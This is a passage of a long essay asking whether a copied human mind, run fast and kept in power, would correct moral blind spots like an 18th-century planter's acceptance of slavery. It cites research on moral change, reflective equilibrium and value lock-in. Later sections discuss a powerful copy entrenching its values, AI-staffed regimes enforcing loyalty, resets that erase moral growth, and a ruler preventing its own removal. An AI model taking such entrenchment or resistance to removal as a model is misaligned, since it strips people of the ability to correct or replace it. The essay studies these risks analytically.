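A conversation with a stranger can also have some effect. In an experiment published in 2016, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers to voters' homes in Miami to talk for about ten minutes about transgender people. The canvassers asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different. Prejudice fell, and the effect lasted at least three months.

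People who change because of those around them can also change back. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage among Republicans fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 41 per cent in 2025. Three years is far too short for cohort replacement to explain the drop, although some supporters may have stopped calling themselves Republicans. Whichever view is right, many people in this debate moved away from it at some point.

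### Do intelligence and training help?

A committee choosing a template would probably want someone clever and good at moral reasoning. It might hope that such a person would notice their own mistakes sooner.

Research on the *bias blind spot*, the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people, gives little support to that hope. This bias is a mistake about one's own reasoning, not a moral blind spot, but it could help a moral blind spot persist. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, described well-known errors of judgment to people and asked how prone to each they and others were. People rated themselves as less prone, and the more intelligent ones did so slightly more. People without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors, so accurate self-knowledge does not explain these ratings.

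That does not make clever people worse reasoners overall. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a forum post correcting press coverage of the study, quotes West and colleagues as saying that most other biases weaken as intelligence rises. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, doubt that the blind spot is entirely real. Participants in these studies read that people in general show a bias before they rate the average person, which tells them what to answer about others but not about themselves. In one experiment by Mandel's group, 74 per cent of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale for bias, while only about half rated themselves that high. The safest conclusion is that intelligence does not reliably help people see their own biases.

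Philosophical training does not seem to make moral judgments much steadier either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers pairs of moral puzzles, such as whether one may kill one person to save five by diverting a runaway trolley or by pushing a man in front of it. The philosophers' verdicts depended on which case they read first, about as much as other people's did. The order also affected whether they later endorsed the general principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to stop and think about other versions of the case before answering. This made no detectable difference, even among philosophers who called themselves experts on the question.

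These puzzles were designed to be difficult, and a philosopher who wavers over trolley problems may be quite firm about slavery. But the result is a reason to doubt that training in moral theory is a safeguard. A template with that training might revise its principles to fit whichever case it happened to consider first, and then defend them skillfully.

A better test is whether moral argument changes what people do. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,332 students at a Californian university into two groups. One read an article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity. Both groups could also watch an optional related video. Before the study, Cokelet and Singer expected the first group to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, partly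 because philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong but report eating about as much of it.

Schwitzgebel was mistaken. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that had studied meat ethics and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the second. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports no sign of a rebound in the two months the researchers monitored. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, reports a follow-up with 730 students, half of whom also watched footage of factory farms.

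One article and one discussion can change behaviour, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to reason with a copy. But the effect was modest, and about seven in eight meat purchases went ahead as before. Vegetarian teaching assistants led all the discussions of meat, and some told their students what they ate. Schwitzgebel and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the argument, the video or the example of a likeable vegetarian made the difference. They chose meat because they thought students' opinions on it were probably unstable, whereas a committee choosing whom to copy would be more likely to pick someone of fifty with a long record of good judgment and settled opinions.

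### What a template could do alone

Most of the changes described here followed pressure or example from other people. This may partly reflect the records, since petitions and friendships leave more trace than private thoughts. But the surveys, which do not depend on such records, also found the most lasting change where public debate was loudest or where other people helped keep the change in place. Kiley and Vaisey found that people who switched political party tended to stay switched, while changes in how liberal or conservative they called themselves tended to fade. Unlike a private opinion, party membership is supported by other members who expect to see you again.

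Someone reflecting alone could probably still correct some moral errors. Given good evidence and no strong reason to resist it, they might drop a false belief about other people's abilities, as Franklin largely did. They might also extend a principle to a case very like one they already accept, as Las Casas did. But it would be unwise to expect them to condemn a practice that they grew up with and that nobody around them questions, and if they did, it could easily take decades.

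Jeremy Bentham is one exception. In about 1785, when England still hanged men for having sex with each other, he wrote an essay arguing that it harmed nobody and should not be a crime. No movement was asking for this, and almost no one in public life would have agreed with him. He seems to have reached this view mainly by applying his own principle, that only harm can justify punishment, to a case that disgusted his contemporaries. But he was afraid of what people would think of him, and he never published the essay.

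## Whether longer reflection would remove the error

John Newton took more than thirty-three years to condemn the slave trade in print. A copy running at a thousand times human speed could think for 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year, without falling ill or having to earn a living. Nobody knows whether a human mind would stay sane for that long, or remember its first century by the end. If it could do both, it would seem to have ample time to discover the mistakes of the person it was copied from.

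### Reflective equilibrium and the better-informed self

Moral reflection often begins when someone notices that their judgments about particular cases conflict with their general principles. They revise whichever they trust less, and repeat this until nothing needs revising. The American philosopher John Rawls called that end state *reflective equilibrium*.

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a man who believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that he may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these three beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

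A slaveholder might similarly believe that nobody may hold an innocent person captive for life, that he may hold the people on his plantation this way, and that they are not relevantly different from anyone else. He could make his beliefs consistent by giving up the second, as Benjamin Lay would have told him to, or the third, as Aristotle would have, because Aristotle thought that natural slaves were different.

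Some philosophers also judge a person's values by what that person would accept after full and informed reflection. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* introduces the idea with an everyday example. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator contains only lemonade, you might bring the lemonade because you expect your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice.

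A living person can only imagine their better-informed self, but a copy could partly become that self, since its makers could give it information and time and then ask what it had concluded. It would still be far from knowing everything. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which tells him that the best possible world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This other self cannot explain the appeal to him, and he cannot tell whether it has found something precious or gone badly wrong.

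### What could the ancient Greeks have programmed?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, asks what the ancient Greeks could have done if they had invented a superintelligent machine and did not want to ruin the future. If they had programmed in their own values, he suggests, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle forever. That is a caricature, and real Greeks might have been more likely to make it preserve slavery, but either way the machine would have locked in their moral errors.

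Telling the machine to do "what is right" would not have helped, because the Greeks would still have had to turn those words into something it could compute. They could have told it to adopt whatever people would believe in a thousand years, but the machine would itself influence those beliefs, and people might damage their own minds in the meantime. The Greeks needed a way to say which changes in values are improvements without knowing where the changes would lead. For an individual, Yudkowsky proposes three, as Arbital lists them:

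1. The person knows more facts, including the likely results of their actions.
2. They consider more arguments and judge better which are valid.
3. They understand themselves better and, to some degree, have more self-control.

The third would help someone who campaigns against green shoes and thinks he does it out of kindness. If he could read a printout of his own emotions, he might find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them, and change his mind. A copy's makers could print out its state, but they probably wouldn't know which numbers represented bitterness.

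In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggests testing such a proposal by imagining that people with appalling morals are building the machine and are sincerely afraid of making a mistake. In his example, a team of al-Qaeda programmers would reject advice to program in liberal values, just as a liberal would reject advice to follow the programmers' reading of the Qur'an. Both might agree to let the machine work out what they would want if they knew more, since each would expect the answer to prove them right.

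Yudkowsky intended this method to find what humanity, rather than one mind, would want if people "had grown up farther together". He warned against predicting what someone would become if they made decisions "alone in a padded cell". A copy that reflected by itself for 1,000 years would be in nearly the same position. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also argue that an AI able to shape humanity's whole future should not be bound by one person's preferences.

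The people who start such a process also have to decide whether to check the result before acting on it. The Greeks might have been horrified that their machine's plans included no glorious deaths, and switched it off. Yudkowsky thinks that Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. But if nobody checks, nobody will catch a fault that makes the machine pursue something worthless. If a copy reached a shocking conclusion after 1,000 years of thought, its makers would likewise have to decide whether it had discovered a moral error or gone insane.

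### A slaveholder of 1770 thinks for a thousand years

Suppose someone copies the mind of a Virginian planter in 1770. He reads widely, worries about his soul and considers himself a kind master. He also believes that Africans cannot manage their own lives and that their liberty matters less than his. He cannot picture Virginia without slavery, and he avoids asking what happens in the slave quarters at night. He has all four sources of moral blind spots: false factual beliefs, a mistake about who counts, a failure to imagine an alternative, and ignorance that suits him.

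Working only from his memories, he could notice that he complains of British tyranny while owning people himself, and he might even free them as a result. But everything he remembers about enslaved people comes from his life as their master, and many of them had good reason to hide their thoughts and abilities from him. Studying those memories for longer could not give him information they don't contain.

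He could also be given true facts, such as how well black children do at school, how many people die on slave ships, and how farms elsewhere manage with paid workers. These facts should correct his false beliefs about Africans' abilities, and the example of the farms might help him imagine Virginia without slavery. But they would not show him that an African's liberty matters as much as his own. Newton knew far more about the cruelty of the slave trade than most of its critics did, but for years he did not join them.

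Having access to the facts would also do little to correct his convenient ignorance if he could choose what to read. He might spend the first two centuries reading about theology and crop rotation to avoid facts he didn't want to face. Carlsmith asks whether, when we imagine a better-informed version of someone, we should force the whole truth on a person who would rather close off inquiry. The makers of a copy would have to decide this in practice, and a copy with enough power could refuse to take in what they wanted it to learn.

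The next addition is *all available arguments*, which could address his mistake about who counts by starting from a principle he already holds. For example, if he believes Parliament may not take his money without his consent, he needs to explain why he may take another man's labour without that man's consent.

Arguments about where his attitudes came from might also help. Dale and Saad compare this to learning that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill that causes that belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If the planter's low regard for Africans comes from an evolved tendency to favour his own group, he should trust it less. But Dale and Saad warn that an AI which learned to reject such tendencies might also stop valuing friends and family. The planter would be right to keep valuing his children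 despite such an argument, but he might then use the same reasoning to keep his view of Africans.

All available arguments would include those for slavery. Someone with a motive to keep his view would have plenty to choose from, so giving him every available argument might strengthen his convenient ignorance.

Finally, the planter could have *conversations with formerly enslaved people as equals*. In 1770 he could have met Olaudah Equiano, a sailor who had bought his freedom four years earlier and later wrote a famous autobiography. To talk as an equal, Equiano would have to be free to contradict the planter, question him and walk out. Such conversations could affect all four sources of his error. Equiano's abilities would be evidence against the planter's beliefs, and his account of enslavement would make it harder to discount the people who suffered it. Equiano earned his own living, so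 he could describe a life without a master. He could also keep asking about what the planter preferred not to consider.

The copied planter might still dismiss Equiano as a rare exception. He would probably need to meet many people over many years, and thinking faster would not shorten that time. At a thousand times human speed, he would wait about six subjective weeks while Equiano talked for an hour. He would have to slow down to hold a normal conversation, so ten years of conversations would take ten calendar years. His makers could give him 1,000 years of solitary thought in one calendar year, but they could not speed up the people he most needed to hear from unless they copied them too.

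Somebody would also have to think of arranging the conversations. Most of the planter's neighbours might have given him sermons and law books, but would never have thought of having him talk with former slaves as equals. Anyone who thought of it would already have begun to see what was wrong with slavery. People copying a mind today may not know whom it should hear from either.

Conversation might not help even if they did know. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, points out that people may one day design digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it, though the servitude might still be bad.

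### Coherent cruelty

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty. This Caligula wants to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs that new facts could correct, and none of his other values conflict with his cruelty, so he would have no reason of his own to change, however long he reflected.

Philosophers disagree about what this Caligula shows. According to *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog summary of an article by the philosopher Sharon Street, followers of Kant think such a person is impossible, because anyone who acts for reasons is committed to certain moral values. Moral realists think he is possible but wrong. Street thinks that what you have reason to do depends on which of your judgments survive scrutiny by the others, so she accepts that Caligula could have a reason to torture people. Anyone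 who thinks torture is wrong whatever the torturer values will find this hard to accept. Hopster, in an article that discusses such coherent eccentrics, reports a broad consensus among philosophers that morality has some objective features.

Street replies that actual people are very unlikely to be so coherent, and that Caligula's reasons might seem less strange if we could imagine him in full detail. She adds that we need not share his reasons and would be entitled to stop him. Her point about actual people is reassuring about copies, because a copied human would start with a mixture of sympathies, principles and habits, and reflecting on the conflicts between them could lead it to revise its values. But being entitled to stop a cruel copy would not protect us if it were too powerful to stop.

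The planter could keep his blind spot without being anything like Caligula, and he might even become consistent by getting rid of his better feelings. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps an enslaved man named Jim escape, although he believes he is wronging Jim's owner. His sympathy is right, but with more self-control he would probably have followed his mistaken principles and turned Jim in.

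Yudkowsky's proposal includes the condition that we be "more the people we wished we were". This works well for someone who feels spiteful towards a colleague and wishes he didn't, but badly for a planter who thinks his pity for his slaves is a weakness, because the person he wishes he were would feel none. Carlsmith asks why our wishes about our desires should automatically overrule the desires themselves, and Huckleberry Finn is a good reason to think they shouldn't.

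### The order of the arguments

Even if the copy eventually heard every argument, its conclusion might depend on the order in which it heard them. A planter who first read the best defence of slavery might interpret everything he read afterwards in light of it. Professional philosophers gave different verdicts on moral puzzles depending on which of two cases they read first, so training in philosophy would not reliably prevent this.

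Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He might now call that brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would think it had shown him a better way to live. If there is no moral truth independent of what people value, it is hard to say which description is correct, or whether his better-informed self should have read the book.

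For the same reason, we should not be reassured if the copy was satisfied with its 1,000 years of reflection. People who come to value something usually approve of the process that led them to value it. If the planter concluded that slavery was just, he would probably think he had reflected well.

Carlsmith considers having ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and having another ten check each step of the reasoning for a thousand years before approving it. But one could always use a hundred copies, or check the checkers, and he finds no natural place to stop. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the result to *define* what the person should value. It matters less to someone who only wants a better answer than the planter would give today. Carlsmith also allows that a person's possible better-informed selves might agree on a good deal even if they differed on the rest.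 For example, he expects that very few of his own would want to torture cats.

As a modest test, the makers could start ten copies from the same *saved state*, a stored snapshot of the mind at one moment, and give each the same books in a different order. If five condemned slavery and five defended it, the makers would know not to trust any one of them. If all ten agreed, the order of the books would probably not be the reason, but they might still share an error because all ten began as the same man. To find out whether his starting point mattered, the makers would have to copy other people, including some who had been slaves.

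### More time to make excuses

Yudkowsky describes a man called Fred who decides to kill Steve. Fred says his reason is that Steve hurts people, but if we could look inside Fred's mind, we would find that he hates Steve and has made up that reason. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good enough reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had planned.

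Fred is a hopeful case, because he already holds a principle that condemns his real motive. But he would have to discover the motive first. If he went on hating Steve and thought about nothing else for a hundred years, he would probably come up with much more persuasive reasons for killing him. The planter could likewise find more persuasive defenses of slavery, especially if he still wanted to think well of the life he remembered.

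People can also reflect sincerely but within limits they have chosen in advance. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, rather than whether it is fundamentally wrong. A religious copy might spend 1,000 years working out what its scripture required without asking whether the scripture was true. A secular copy might do the same with its belief in human rights or in the special importance of human beings.

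Refusing to follow an argument to its end is not always a fault. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that endless ethical reflection would leave you unable to justify putting your partner before a stranger. Most people would buy the present anyway, and it would be odd to call this a moral blind spot. But the planter might defend loyalty to his family and class in the same way.

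The template's motives would therefore matter a great deal. Some people want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Others want particular good things, such as helping the poor, and would keep wanting them even if they learned that something else was better. People who want whatever is best have more reason to look for their own mistakes, so a committee might do well to choose one of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such people are uncommon. They suspect most people would find the idea of reflecting on "the good" confusing, or would expect it to leave their views mostly unchanged.

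### Would reflection lead everyone to the same place?

Optimists can point out that much moral disagreement is about facts. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Aristotle relied on false claims about slaves, Jefferson on false claims about black people, and Malebranche on false claims about animals. If most grave moral errors rest on false factual claims like these, a copy with good information would lose many of them without unusual moral insight.

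Yudkowsky adds that people who think humans are too rotten to be trusted must be comparing them with something better. A human mind imagined that better thing, so we already have the ability to recognise it, and a faithful copy would have it too. This is a good reply to someone who despairs of human nature, but it is less reassuring about the planter, who could recognise kindness and justice and still not think that Africans were owed them.

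Many moral realists expect reflective people to converge, because they think there is a moral truth to find. If each year of reflection removed 1 per cent of a person's remaining error, about 60 per cent of it would be left after 50 years but only 0.004 per cent after 1,000. A copy with that much time could then remove nearly all of its error, which a person could not do in an ordinary lifetime.

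However, we might lack ability more than time. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that our greatest philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do the task. If so, a copy that was faster than the original person but no cleverer might spend 1,000 years doing philosophy badly.

Moorhouse and MacAskill do not expect most people to converge on the right values, even under good conditions. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres will still be near each other, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Similarly, people might agree now because they have thought so little. If reflection were a random walk, the typical distance between two people's views would grow with the square root of the time spent reflecting, so 1,000 years would leave them ten times as far apart as ten years.

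Neither of these pictures is likely to be right about every question. There is plenty of evidence to help different minds agree about what enslaved people can do, but it is much less clear what would help them agree about how much happiness is worth giving up for freedom.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think there are problems whether or not moral truths exist. If they do, people who reflect are more likely to agree about them, but the truth might be so far from what anyone wants that people would refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there are no moral truths, what is right for a person will be closer to what they already care about, but different people have less reason to end up agreeing. Even two people who had decided that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what sort of brain or machine produces the most of them.

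Dale and Saad consider a gloomier possibility, that natural selection shaped our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, which need not have anything to do with moral truth. On the most ambitious version of this argument, no path we could know of leads from our present values to the correct ones, and longer reflection would only make our mistakes more consistent. Dale and Saad think that arguments that try to discredit all our values at once are arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs.

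Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask for more than the planter's case requires. They want to know whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a future nearly as good as possible. A copy could come to see that slavery was wrong and still fall far short of that. But if a future's value is the product of several factors, as in their model, one badly wrong answer can destroy most of that value, and giving up slavery would not be enough.

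They report that a surprising number of their early readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and then bringing it about, but they themselves put more hope in bargaining. If just some people reached the right values, they could trade with others who wanted different things, much as a rich collector could buy most of the world's Julius Caesar coins from owners who would rather have the money. This could produce a very good future even if most people never changed their minds. A copy that ruled alone would not need to bargain, so people with better values would have nothing to offer it in exchange for acting on those values.

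## What happens to an error when the copy is lasting and powerful

If a copied planter still believed in slavery after 1,000 years of thought, he would do little harm as long as nobody had to obey him. The danger comes from a copy that keeps power, because its errors could outlast everyone who might have corrected them.

The danger is value lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines global value lock-in as happening at a particular time if, before then, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The paper is mainly about lock-in that lasts for millions of years, but an error can do terrible harm in far less time. The Pennsylvania Quakers took 88 years to ban slaveholding after the first petition, and many people lived and died as slaves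 in the meantime.

On this definition, a ruler can cause lock-in while remaining free to change its mind. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill finds the term awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can escape, whereas in some of the most important cases the people in power could change their views but never do. One example would be a copy that was free to reconsider slavery for 500 years and never did. Finnveden and colleagues accept another drawback of their definition, which is that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze someone's present opinions from the views a thoughtful society settled on after long reflection.

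### What keeps a copy's values in place

A copy would not age or die, so generational turnover would never remove its views from power. Forethought says death makes it harder for any set of values to persist, and asks the reader to imagine that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, thinks the problem of succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

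But a ruler who cannot die of old age may still lose power. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. A long life does not guarantee fixed values either. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly.

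Exact storage would remove another source of change, the gradual loss of what earlier people thought, because a stored mind could answer new questions itself. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined, so later readers have to decide what the text implies, and their answers change.

Its operators could also protect it against damage. Suppose each stored digit, a 0 or a 1, has a one in a thousand chance of flipping. If the operators keep three copies of the digit and use the majority value, the chance of a wrong result falls to about three in a million. With five copies, it falls to about one in a hundred million. Keeping the whole mind in many places would also protect it from fires and earthquakes. These measures would preserve a belief in natural slavery as reliably as a childhood memory.

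Governments have also changed because the people who served them disagreed or lost faith. A coup usually needs soldiers who join it or choose not to resist it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that a regime finds it hard to keep its supporters loyal, and that AI supporters would make this much easier. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested that a government could copy one saved mind billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police. There could be enough copies to watch everyone else in the country.

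Such a government would have no one like John Woolman in it, unless someone had chosen him as the template. Its officials might also mistake their agreement for evidence that they were right, even though they all began as the same person. Still, copied humans are not ideal for the purpose. Finnveden and colleagues point out that each copy might pursue its own happiness and come into conflict with the others. They expect newly designed AI systems to arrive sooner and to give their makers more control over the systems' goals.

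Finally, enough power would protect the copy from rebellion, elections and the example of other countries. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. If the copy ruled the whole world, there would be no other countries to compare with. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a government with loyal AI systems and overwhelming force could usually let people say what they liked, because they could not threaten it. So the copy might not need to censor protests like the Germantown petition, since it could safely ignore them.

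### Starting again from a saved state

Error correction doesn't stop a copy from learning. It only keeps the program running correctly, and a copy that reads a book and changes its mind is still running correctly. To undo such changes, its operators could *reset* it, replacing the running copy with one from a saved state and erasing whatever it had learned since.

Shulman first describes repeatedly restarting a saved mind as a way to get more work done. An operator would save a worker's mind when it was rested and alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. The same method could keep a workforce loyal. The operator would test one saved mind exhaustively, using staged situations and direct inspection of its software, and then employ only copies of it. After a short period of work, a fresh copy would replace each one, "preventing ideological drift". The copies would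 have to accept deletion, but Shulman thinks some people would. They might regard it as no worse than forgetting a night of drinking, or be willing to die for a cause, as some soldiers are.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest a less drastic use of resets, for decisions that are unfamiliar or especially important. The institution in charge would

1. start a fresh copy of the original mind from its saved state;
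2. tell it only what it needs to know to judge the question;
3. start more copies and brief them in different ways, letting some advise on how to brief the others;
4. have them all discuss what to do.

Forethought compares a similar scheme to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution instead of the Supreme Court. Madison owned slaves, so a country that kept consulting the Madison of 1787 would keep getting an eighteenth-century slaveholder's opinion on every question about race.

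*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that an AI system with objectives set in 2026 might take too little account of digital minds or people in the far future, and might be too entrenched to modify by 2050. Unlike a fixed rule, a person copied in 2026 could hear the arguments of 2050 and accept them, even just after a reset. But someone would have to persuade each new copy from the beginning, and some changes of mind, like John Newton's, take far longer than a briefing.

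A reset removes everything the copy has learned, so it deletes moral growth along with value drift. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would also block changes that come from reflection, and that many people would want to keep those changes. They add that an institution that feared drift enough could build a simple AI system to recognise any argument that had unsettled a copy and keep that argument from all later copies. The Quaker overseers of the press suppressed antislavery writing in much the same way for decades, with far weaker tools.

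Resetting a human mind might also be wrong in itself. Finnveden and colleagues say it would raise severe ethical problems. If each reset amounts to a death, the victim could complain only beforehand, and its replacement would not remember it.

Resets could also put a group at a disadvantage. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson argues that when copies have adapted to different jobs, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that kept returning to a single saved mind would therefore innovate less. A rival that let its copies learn might overtake it, but a ruler with no rivals could tolerate slower innovation.

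### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and show only how much resets could matter. A large number of copies all start with the same blind spot, and in any decade, a copy that still has it has a 5 per cent chance of noticing it. If nobody resets the copies, the chance that a copy has not noticed the error after 50 decades, or 500 years, is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, so about 92 per cent of the copies will have noticed it by then.

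Now suppose that operators reset every copy at the end of each decade. The share of copies that have noticed the error reaches 5 per cent just before each reset, then returns to zero, so it never exceeds 5 per cent however long this continues. If successive copies held one job for 500 years, an average of 2.5 of the 50 would notice the error (50 × 0.05), and a reset would erase each discovery. Deciding by majority vote would make matters worse. If three copies voted at the end of a decade, the chance that at least two had noticed the error would be only 0.7 per cent.

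Someone who favours resets could fairly reply that this leaves out value drift. Suppose, then, that each copy also has a 2 per cent chance per decade of becoming permanently corrupt, whether or not it has noticed the error. Without resets, the results would be:

| Years | Noticed the error | Became corrupt | Noticed the error and did not become corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| 100 | 40% | 18% | 33% |
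| 200 | 64% | 33% | 43% |
| 500 | 92% | 64% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 87% | 13% |

With these numbers, the share of copies in good condition peaks at about 44 per cent after roughly 250 years and then falls. Resetting the copies every decade would keep corruption at 2 per cent or less, but at any given time at least 95 per cent of them would have the original blind spot.

Nobody knows the real rates, or whether they would stay constant. A copy might need 20 years among its critics before it began to doubt itself. If so, resetting it every ten years would leave it no chance of noticing the error.

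### Telling growth from corruption

It would be better to keep the changes that correct errors and delete only the others, but somebody would have to tell them apart.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit a large estate and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and to think of him then as a "corrupted later self", not the man she made the promise to. In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that if the older man really is a different self, the younger one had no right to give away his land. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed after twenty years, so perhaps her younger self's promise no longer binds her.

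A saved state is like the young Russian, and an overseer who resets the copy is like his wife. Most readers probably side with the young man because they approve of giving land to peasants. But a young landowner who believed in serfdom could ask his wife for the same promise, in case he ever became soft enough to free his serfs, and it would protect his ideals just as well.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs that new information has changed a mind's values when it should not have:

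- What the mind now wants plainly contradicts its original values, as any sensible listener would agree.
- A less-informed version of the same mind, after hearing a fair summary, is sure that the later version has broken a rule it never wanted broken.
- The mind's verdict depends on something that it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

Suppose the planter copied in 1770 spends thirty years talking with former slaves and decides that black people should be free and have the same rights as he does. This contradicts his original values, and the saved version of his earlier self would be horrified. Someone overseeing the copy who used either fact as the test for reversing a change would erase one of the best changes he ever went through. It would be fairer to him to check whether he would have reached the same conclusion if he had heard the arguments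 in a different order, because that test does not treat his old values as the standard.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes another possible standard, under which a new value can count as an improvement if it addresses an error or omission in the old one. Benjamin Franklin's change of view would meet this standard, because he had been wrong about what black children could learn. So would Las Casas's, because he had left Africans out of a principle he already applied to Indians. But people can disagree about what was missing. In 1740, George Whitefield left open whether Christians might buy slaves, and he could later have said that he had overlooked Abraham's slaves.

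Even small changes can be hard to interpret. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) describes groups of people who took fewer features of a moral choice into account in later sessions. Perhaps they had stopped considering all the information, in which case an AI system that learns from them should probably ignore the change. Or perhaps they had worked out what mattered to them, in which case the system should follow the change.

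If the copy came to see an error that overseers from its own era shared, they would probably mistake the change for a malfunction and reset it. Overseers born centuries later might judge the template's errors better, but their own values could have drifted, especially if the copy had controlled their schools.

Leaving the copy alone is risky too. Power would give it new reasons to deceive itself, and people who wanted favours would flatter it. If it came to enjoy ruling and decided that nobody else was fit to do so, it would probably regard the change as moral growth.

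### What the remedies would cost

One compromise is to update the saved state after a review. In the invented example, a panel could examine each copy at the end of each decade and save the changed mind as the new starting point if it approved of the changes. Suppose the panel approved half of the corrections and one corruption in ten. After 500 years, about 72 per cent of the saved states would be free of the original error and about 10 per cent would be corrupt. That is much better than resetting every copy or resetting none. But if the panel shared the error and approved one correction in fifty, just 5 per cent of the saved states would be free of it. The panel would also gain a great deal of power, since it would choose which version of the ruler survived.

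Each copy could instead write a letter to its successor. This would take fewer resources, and a good argument can be passed on in writing. But thirty years of friendships cannot, and a corrupt copy could also write a persuasive letter.

A time limit on the copy's authority would give other people a regular chance to replace the copy. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after, for example, 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson told Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". The countries that set up Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and replaced them nine years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

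Expiry dates can limit the damage from a bad bargain. Until 1808, the American constitution stopped Congress from banning slave imports and stopped anyone from amending the clause that protected them. Congress passed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the constitution allowed.

A fast copy's term in office could be measured in calendar time or in the copy's subjective time. At a thousand times human speed, a 20-year term would last 20,000 subjective years, while a term of 20 subjective years would end in about a week. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. Frequent terms could interrupt long projects and replace a good ruler with a worse one, and they work only if the copy can't prevent its own removal. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" to describe how a government that was secure for ten years could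 use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40.

Reversible decisions would make it easier for later people to undo mistakes. Evan Williams uses the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 in the hope of preventing the Civil War, as a warning. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked further amendments on the subject, but too few states ratified it. Williams argues that even slavery's defenders should have recognised that they might be wrong, and that a disastrous war was better than making the policy permanent.

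A ruler that can reverse any decision can't make a firm promise. If every law is easy to repeal, so are the laws that protect unpopular minorities. Some decisions also do permanent harm whichever way they go. If the copy postpones a decision about factory farming until it is certain, it cannot bring back the animals slaughtered in the meantime.

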